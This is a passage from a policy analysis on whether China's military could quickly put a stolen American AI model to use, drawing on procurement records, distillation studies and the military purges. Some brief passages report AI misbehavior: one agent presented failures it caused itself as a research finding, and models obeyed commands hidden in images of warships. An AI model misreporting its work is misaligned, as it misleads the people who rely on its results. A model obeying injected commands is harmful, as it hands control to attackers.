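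The history of aircraft carriers suggests that the new drone command could help or hurt. It could repeat Britain's mistake of moving its naval aviators into the air force if it takes experts away from the Army and Navy. But it might help the military adopt drones, as Moffett's bureau helped the Navy adopt aircraft, if it gives those experts funding and a career while they continue to work with ordinary units.

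Its existence on paper will therefore be weak evidence that the American military has adapted. Better evidence would be drone officers reaching the highest ranks, or a service giving up some crewed aircraft to pay for drones. A better model would not bring about either change, because both depend on decisions about budgets and promotions that the military could have made at any time since it first had useful drones.

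### Whether agents can supply the missing organization

People who expect access to matter most argue that AI agents will do much of the work that now holds organizations back. Epoch AI tested a similar claim by giving agents its own employees' tasks, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Graders judged the results by the standards they would use for a human colleague.

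In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because a person would still have had to find and fix mistakes in every task. The models did better on well-defined work such as programming than on work that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

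That kind of mistake would be dangerous for a military staff. An agent analyzing an exercise might report that a unit responds slowly when the agent had actually recorded the times incorrectly. Ondrejka notes that cyber failures tend to be obvious because servers go down, whereas planning systems "fail quietly" and may reveal their errors only in a crisis. An army would still need officers who can recognize a bad analysis, and a rigid army lacks such officers.

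In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard on any of its tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two score about equally on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, so benchmark results are a poor guide to how well a model does real office work. A thief who chose a model by its benchmark scores could easily pick the less useful one. The models also tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work.

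These results will probably not hold for long. The leading score rose from 65 to 82 percent in the three weeks between the two reports, although changes in the tasks or the grading could explain part of the increase. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives similar evidence from paid freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent.

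So a model that is too unreliable to run a supply office today may be able to run one within a year or two. If progress continues at this rate, the shortage of engineers and analysts that Ding and Dafoe consider so important could matter much less. This would make a stolen model more valuable to a force with few skilled people.

But the tests begin after an organization has done part of the work. A freelance project comes with a client who knows what they want and will pay for it, and Epoch's agents did not have to persuade anyone to share data or give up a responsibility. Whether an agent would have helped before the Minab strike depends on which account of the strike is correct. If the cause was a note that nobody saw, in a system that nobody had connected to another, an agent with access to both systems might have found it in seconds. If senior officers received warnings and ignored them,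 an agent would only have added another warning.

### Organizational investment in companies

Companies offer a larger sample than armies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares 417 American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations, with 11,784 that apparently had not. Chatterji and some of the coauthors work for OpenAI, and the rest were its paid contractors.

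The companies that adopted it were much larger, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424 for the rest. They had also invested more in their own organization. Chatterji and colleagues estimated this organizational capital, as economists often do, by adding up each firm's past spending on sales, management, training and other overhead, with older spending counting for less. A company with roughly 2.7 times as much of it per employee was about two percentage points more likely to adopt, a sizable difference given that adopters made up only about 3 percent of the sample.

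In one way this is a better test of Horowitz's idea than his own study of terrorist groups. The investment figures are from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so nobody could have inferred the companies' capacity from their later adoption. The measure is also much closer than a group's founding date to what he means by organizational capital.

The link between overhead spending and ChatGPT adoption still doesn't prove that companies needed the earlier investment to adopt, and Chatterji and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as causal. Firms that spend heavily on overhead employ many people who write, plan and sell, which is the work that ChatGPT does best. A mining company may have declined to buy it because most of its employees drive trucks. Companies with more plant and equipment per employee were generally less likely to adopt, other things being equal. The Gillis raised the same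 difficulty about groups that never used suicide attacks.

Some of the supposed non-adopters may have bought a rival product from Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's sales staff also give more attention to large companies. When Chatterji and colleagues left out technology companies and other research-heavy industries, the estimated effect of organizational investment fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. The purchase records show only who bought the product, so finding out whether the investment is necessary would require giving the product to randomly chosen companies and seeing whether the poorly organized ones failed to benefit.

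Usage after the purchase gives some support to each side. Among companies that had adopted ChatGPT by June 2025, its text output roughly quadrupled over the next nine months. Organizations evidently keep finding uses long after they get access, as Horowitz would expect. But in early 2026, use accelerated at the same time in companies that had adopted at very different dates. If each company's own learning had driven the acceleration, it should have come earlier in companies that started earlier. The shared timing suggests a common cause, such as better models or features, which supports the argument that access to a stronger model matters.

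Early-career employees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same company, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. The number of messages is a crude measure, since one question from an executive may matter more than 20 from a trainee. Still, the employees who use AI most, whose counterparts in an army would be lieutenants and sergeants, have the least power to reorganize the company around it.

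Small organizations may be able to avoid much of the reorganization. In *The Deployment Wall*, Costa (2026) argues that companies mostly fail to profit from AI because of poor data, access rules and unchanged working methods, and that the choice of model matters little. Costa works for a firm that helps companies install such systems, and the paper presents a framework rather than new measurements. However, Costa concedes that the quality of the model may matter more for very small organizations with simple data and few rules, which describes a hacking team much better than a naval headquarters.

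New organizations may also have an advantage. Chatterji and colleagues cite research finding that startups built around AI are smaller, flatter and more dependent on engineers than comparable firms. A state with a rigid army could similarly create a new unit for its stolen model and leave the existing staffs as they are. The unit might learn quickly, but to affect more than its own work, it would need authority over ships, aircraft or troops that belong to other commands.

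## How ready China's military is to absorb a stolen model

China's leaders often create new military organizations to handle new technology. At the end of 2015 they set up the Strategic Support Force to run space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare for the PLA. In April 2024 they replaced it with three smaller forces: the Aerospace Force for space, the Cyberspace Force for hacking, and the Information Support Force for the networks that connect the rest of the military. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, counts these changes among the reforms meant to help the PLA take up new technology. They show that the PLA can reorganize quickly when Xi Jinping, China's leader, orders it to. But the second reorganization suggests that the first had disappointed him, and reorganizing does not by itself give the PLA's roughly two million people a better network.

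The reforms are part of a longer plan. Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping stages (Stokes, 2024). Mechanization means fielding modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatization means linking them through networks such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization means building AI and other new technologies into the whole force, which Chinese writers expect to lead to "intelligentized warfare". Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, and he wants the PLA's modernization largely complete by 2035.

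Bresnick notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on intelligentized warfare and that the definitions are vague on purpose, so it is unclear what the concept requires of a brigade or a ship's crew. Two related ideas are more concrete. "System destruction warfare" means paralyzing an opponent by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. "Multi-domain precision warfare" means using AI to find the weak points to strike. A stolen model might help find them by comparing satellite pictures with intercepted messages to work out which relay station a group of ships depends on. The PLA would still need the pictures, the intercepts and a missile unit that gets the answer before the ships move.

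### Critical task, experiments and age

On Horowitz's three measures the PLA looks fairly flexible, although the evidence for each is thin.

China's military doctrine defines the PLA's job broadly. The PLA expects to win by breaking up the enemy's systems, so it is not tied to one kind of weapon the way the Royal Navy was tied to the battleship. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul write in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) that the PLA considers information the decisive element of modern war, so better software fits its view of its job. But the PLA is the Communist Party's army, and its job includes keeping the Party in power. Every sizable unit has a political commissar who shares authority with the commander, and a Party committee makes the important decisions. A better AI model would not change this arrangement, which protects the leadership from disloyal generals but is a poor fit for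 a command system that has to act within minutes.

Horowitz measures experimentation by its share of the military budget, which China does not publish. Probasco and colleagues provide a rough substitute. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid on a contract) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, or about 12 a day. Most have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none that they identified is for a major weapons system. They conclude that the PLA is trying many things quickly to see what works.

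The PLA is experimenting a lot. The American carrier trials of the 1920s mattered because the Naval War College used the results to change how the fleet fought, and a request for bids does not show whether anyone in the PLA uses its results this way.

The PLA is also young by Horowitz's measure. It is 77 years old counting from the last change of regime, in 1949, or 47 if its costly invasion of Vietnam in 1979 was a major defeat. By either count, it would be more adaptable than the American armed forces, but age is the weakest of the three indicators.

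### Data, networks, testing and trust

China's official plans for military AI are ambitious, but Chinese military writers are less confident. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead.

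Many of their complaints concern data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exist only on paper, which causes errors and keeps other units from using them. Others said that the PLA keeps poor track of its data and that the services have trouble sharing them. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so much of its data about fighting come from exercises, some of which lack the scale and intensity of combat. A targeting system trained on data from such exercises might behave differently in a war.

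They also worried about the networks. Drones produce more video than the available links can carry, and jamming can cut the links. Information often stays on the aircraft or vehicle that collected it because it can't reach a processing center in real time. Organizations also develop equipment without common standards, in what one article called "scattered and chaotic conditions", so their systems may not work together.

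The writers also doubted the PLA's ability to test AI. No force can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the PLA lacked agreed standards for the tests it could run. Many of them distrusted systems whose reasoning nobody could explain. They feared that such a system might attack Chinese troops or civilians, or turn a crisis into a war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, Josh Baughman of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found that Chinese policymakers were also wary of using generative AI in the military without careful testing.

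American officers make many of the same complaints, so these articles do not show that the PLA is worse off than the US military. Some writers may have exaggerated problems that their laboratories wanted money to solve, and others may have left out worse ones. Bresnick warns that many of the writers had no access to the PLA's most advanced work.

The articles are also old, and they mostly concern systems trained for a single military job rather than general language models like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. A current language model can read a scanned logbook, and it can translate an intercepted message without being trained on wartime data. Stealing a better one would therefore ease part of the data problem. It would not improve the radio links, and it could make testing harder because the PLA could not ask the developer how the model behaves.

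An older study by CSET, the Georgetown center where Bresnick works, found that too few PLA personnel had the necessary security clearances and technical literacy. It also cited limited data and a shortage of high-end chips. Theft would make the personnel problem worse, because only people with the right clearance could practice on a secret American model, whereas an officer can learn to use DeepSeek at home.

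### Military-civil fusion

China's leaders expect civilian companies to make up for many of these weaknesses. The state pushes companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology under a policy called military-civil fusion. Probasco and colleagues report that China's big defense firms have struggled to develop what intelligentization requires, so the PLA increasingly looks for it elsewhere.

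*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who wins the Chinese military's AI contracts. Its data cover 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and 1,560 winning organizations, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. Among the 338 organizations that won more than once, firms from outside the traditional defense industry took 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that state-owned companies lead military AI procurement, which could be true if a few of them win many contracts each.

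Some barriers remain under the policy. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies. But the PLA makes exceptions, since it asks for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023.

Access to so many firms is an advantage for a force that wants to adapt a general model to hundreds of jobs. If the model were stolen, secrecy would make it harder to use those firms, and the PLA might have to rely on a few state institutes instead.

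### What the PLA has done with Llama and DeepSeek

The PLA has had several years to work with models that anyone can download, and its record with them is the best guide to what it would do with a stolen one.

In an early case reported by Reuters (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), six Chinese researchers published a paper in June 2024 presenting a military tool built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The tool was meant to answer questions and handle intelligence, but there is no public evidence that any unit used it. Meta called the use of Llama unauthorized but could not stop it.

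The Chinese military's interest grew quickly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found several notices from military units that wanted to use DeepSeek. By March, a unit in Anhui Province wanted it to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in a new cyber range, a practice network for hackers. In August 2025, a unit asked for a system that used DeepSeek to translate, pick out key information, draft documents and analyze flight paths. Other units wanted it to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles or to help with propaganda and "psychological attack".

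The Anhui notice gives a rough idea of the PLA's speed. The unit asked for the system about two months after R1's release. If its contractor then needed three to six months, the usual time in the earlier requests, the range would have been ready five to eight months after the release. That is fast for a military, but a stolen model with a six-month lead in hacking would have lost most or all of that lead by then. The PLA should be able to adopt the next model faster, because the range and its software would already exist.

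These purchases are a very small part of what the PLA buys. Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders naming DeepSeek in 2025 and one naming Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of DeepSeek notices in six months. The procurement platform they searched posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million over that period. Secret purchases would not appear there. Cheung and Lau also report that some pilot projects have begun, and that PLA experts hope to use DeepSeek at every stage from intelligence gathering to command.

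In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. It is mainly about American companies that use them, but the committees also looked at Chinese military purchasing. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists some of what they found:

- In October 2024 the PLA asked for Zhipu's GLM models for an office network and wanted to be able to adapt them itself.
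- In January 2026 the PLA looked for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system.
- A notice of July 10 asked for DeepSeek in a cyber range, in the same terms as the Anhui notice. The two may belong to one project.

The PLA has also explored using Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks to write software and run agents, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Despite that headline, the records describe what the PLA wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

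Some of the hardware is modest too. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, versions with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. Together, 16 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, which is plenty for these two models but too little for the uncompressed 2-terabyte frontier model in the earlier illustration. To use a stolen model of that size, a unit with similar equipment would need more servers or a smaller model distilled from the stolen one.

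### Distilling American models

Chinese military researchers have also used American models that they could not download. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analyzed more than 60 of the papers and published his own account, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). The examples below come from Cheung's account and from the Reuters article as carried by Aaj News, *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

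| Institution | Model distilled | Task |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Summarizing software code inside military networks |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Improving a smaller model's performance |
| North University of China, which has ties to the weapons industry | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Classifying text for social media monitoring |
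| PLA National University of Defense Technology | An image-processing model | Analyzing video aboard drones that have lost contact |
| Academy of Military Science | A target-recognition model | Simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines |

Only the first three cases clearly involve American models. Aaj News does not say who made the models in the last two, in which researchers aimed to shrink a program enough to run on a drone or field equipment.

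The GPT-3.5 case shows most clearly why a military would want stolen weights. The researchers in Unit 96941 considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified material, since anything they typed in would go to the company. They therefore had GPT-3.5 summarize code and trained a domestic model on the summaries, so that the military could run the result on its own networks. They reported no significant difference in quality between the two models' summaries. With the weights of GPT-3.5, they could have skipped all of this. (Reuters describes the unit as an intelligence and cyber warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.)

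Papers and patents are evidence of research interest, but the military may never adopt what they describe, and a patented invention may never have been built. Cheung estimates that researchers publish experiments one to two years after doing them, so these papers describe work on the models of 2023 and 2024. He reasonably treats them as a minimum estimate of what Chinese researchers can do now. A later Reuters review of more than 300 documents, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found Chinese organizations using increasingly sophisticated methods, but it covered civilian as well as military work.

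Cheung is less consistent about how much distillation matters. He calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models in his summary, but not decisive in his conclusion. The second claim is easier to defend, because papers about small, specialized models provide little evidence of how China's best models became good.

The same researchers are learning how these models fail. A group at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed them. Officers who know about this result have good reason not to connect a stolen Claude to their targeting cameras.

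### The purges

Xi's purge of senior officers is the most obvious reason to doubt that the PLA could reorganize itself around AI. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Zhang was vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the PLA, and Liu ran its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience.

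Many others had been purged before them. CSIS estimated in February that the purges had probably removed more than 100 senior commanders since 2022, according to *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026). In September the Politburo expelled Zhang and Liu from the Party, according to *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (The Straits Times, 2026). Another 33 expulsions followed on October 29, and *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that only two of the commission's seven seats were then filled. Xi holds one, and the other belongs to Zhang Shengmin, who has led the purges and has never commanded troops in the field. He has since joined the Politburo, according to *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026).

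The damage to AI adoption should be greatest where adoption requires the most reorganization. A joint command system needs someone who can make the army, navy, air force and missile troops share data and give up some control. That person would naturally sit in the Joint Staff Department, which had no chief in August. New generals had taken over several important commands by then, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). An acting commander is unlikely to start a fight over budgets, and officers who have seen a hundred superiors disappear may be reluctant to report that a trial failed.

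Yet the PLA kept trying to buy AI throughout the purges. Its interest in DeepSeek grew during 2025, when the purges were well underway, and it was looking for servers for an AI command system in the same month that Zhang and Liu were purged. These requests are evidence that the purges did not stop small projects, which a unit can run without much help from senior leaders, but not that the projects worked.

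The purges could even help adoption, because they have removed many people who could block change, as did the lost wars and revolutions Olson describes. The comparison is imperfect, because Xi has left the hierarchy in place and given its members a strong reason to avoid risks. But a general who owes his post to Xi may be slow to object if Xi wants a new system.

Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the turn to AI, which Xi hopes can compensate for them. Probasco and colleagues also think the PLA wants AI decision support partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. If so, Goldfarb and Lindsay's warning applies especially to the PLA, because a headquarters that buys software to make up for weak staff has few people who can tell when the software is wrong.

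The PLA's newspaper, the PLA Daily, takes the opposite position. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles and counted those that explicitly left the final decision in AI-supported operations to a human commander. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of this rise came from a general increase in AI coverage, from 967 articles to 2,513. The share of AI articles defending the commander's authority rose from about 5 percent to 6 percent. Lim points out that the newspaper prints only what the institution authorizes, so the counts reflect the PLA's official position rather than what officers think.

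That position is compatible with using a stolen model to draft plans or sort intelligence, but much less so with letting agents take over a commander's decisions, which is also the use most likely to threaten officers' careers. No published study appears to have measured how the purges affect AI adoption. The most plausible guess is that they slow the large reorganizations but make little difference to a hacking unit.

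### The case for fast absorption

The best argument that the PLA would absorb a stolen model quickly rests on China's civilian economy. Chinese universities graduate well over a million engineers a year, several times as many as American universities do. China's AI companies are months behind the frontier, so their staff already know how to run and adapt very large models. Imperial Russia had no comparable supply of engineers or experienced companies when it tried to electrify its army.

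China is also the leading manufacturer of small drones. McFaul and Bresnick have seen military requests for drones made by DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, and for robotic dogs made by Unitree. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Guidance software quickly proved useful in Ukraine because the drones, crews and repair shops were already there. China could supply the drones in enormous numbers, but it is much harder to tell how many trained crews the PLA has.

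Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese subsidies and tax incentives encourage companies to adapt civilian products for military use, which gives the PLA advances in manufacturing, robotics and batteries without long procurement cycles. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* summarizes their article. In their view, the PLA is betting on incremental gains and is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs". Such a force would probably put a stolen model into its existing systems without first designing a new way of fighting around it. The large output of J-20s shows that Chinese industry can mass-produce an imperfect design once the state decides to.

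Those systems may be easy to upgrade. In about two years, PLA units asked for or tried models from at least five Chinese developers. A server that has to run both DeepSeek and Qwen can probably run a third model if it has enough memory. The PLA also has experience putting a model on an isolated network and adapting it there, as it would have to do with a stolen American model.

This argument makes a strong case that the PLA could install a stolen model quickly, but a weaker case that the theft would be valuable, since the PLA could install the next Kimi just as fast. It also depends on the existing systems being worth upgrading. If officers ignore DeepSeek's summaries because they do not trust them, better summaries from Claude may not help.

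### The units that could move first

The PLA's hackers could use a stolen model soonest, because it would fit into work they already do. Probasco and colleagues cite the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon intrusions into American telecommunications and other infrastructure as evidence of China's skill. The hackers may also have help from the AI company Zhipu. The House committees reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit has a channel to Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

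Such a channel would also make stealing a model less useful. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete exploits about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, its developer had considered too dangerous to release. A unit with access to Zhipu's engineers might get an even better, unpublished version.

The military's laboratories are almost as ready. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science or the National University of Defense Technology could run a stolen model in private, without false accounts, and use it to train the small models they want for drones. Their work would reach the rest of the force only when someone turned it into equipment.

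The following times are rough judgments based mainly on the American and Ukrainian cases and the PLA's procurement deadlines. They assume that the necessary chips are available.

| Part of the PLA | What it already has | What would still hold it back | Time to useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and cyber intelligence units | Operators, targets, an interest in DeepSeek for training | Secrecy, testing for backdoors | Weeks to a few months |
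| Research institutes | Experience with distillation | Turning prototypes into equipment | Weeks for research, years for weapons |
| Translators and staff offices | Isolated networks, trials of Chinese models | Clearances, limits on who may know | About six months or more |
| Drone units | Strong suppliers, requests for group control | Small onboard computers, jamming, trained crews | Many months, through smaller models |
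| Joint headquarters | Requests for command software | Data sharing, Party control, vacant posts | Two years or more |

The first two groups could do serious harm with only a few thousand people. A hacking unit can use a stolen model even if the navy has not digitized its logbooks. But it cannot give the navy a working command system, and its success would be a poor guide to how a fleet would fight near Taiwan.

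### Signs of real absorption

Outsiders mostly see the requests for bids that the PLA chooses to publish. They do not see its classified purchases or learn which contractors delivered something useful. Probasco and colleagues state that the requests they studied cannot show adoption, and those documents have since disappeared from the internet. It is even harder to observe whether staff officers act on a model's advice.

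Repeat procurement would be the easiest sign of adoption to find. If a unit pays for a second year of support, buys more chips for the same system or orders training for new operators, it probably uses the system. If five other units then buy the same system, its use has begun to spread. But the 338 repeat winners in McFaul and colleagues' data show only that the PLA returns to some suppliers. A second request for the same product can even mean that the first request failed.

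Exercises would be more informative, provided the opposing side was free to win. In a useful exercise, that side would jam the links, plant false data and force the staff to work out that the model had gone wrong. A report that a brigade lost because it trusted its software would be better evidence of serious use than a report of a flawless victory.

Training would show how far the technology had spread beyond specialists. A required course for sergeants, or a change in what the staff colleges teach, would mean that the PLA expects ordinary units to depend on AI, while a short course for a few engineers would mean little. Some evidence may already exist in the requests related to education and training, most of which Probasco and colleagues set aside for later study.

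New career fields would be the strongest sign that the PLA is ready, since they are expensive and hard to fake. The PLA would have to recruit people to supervise AI agents, give them a rank structure and let some of them rise to command. The US Navy did this for its aviators when it reserved carrier commands for them. If the PLA's AI specialists still work for officers who regard them as technicians ten years from now, it will have acquired the technology without making the organizational changes needed to use it well.

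None of these signs would show where the model came from. A brigade that works well with a stolen Claude would look much like one that works well with Kimi. A better clue to a theft would be Chinese military hackers suddenly doing things that no Chinese model is known to be able to do.
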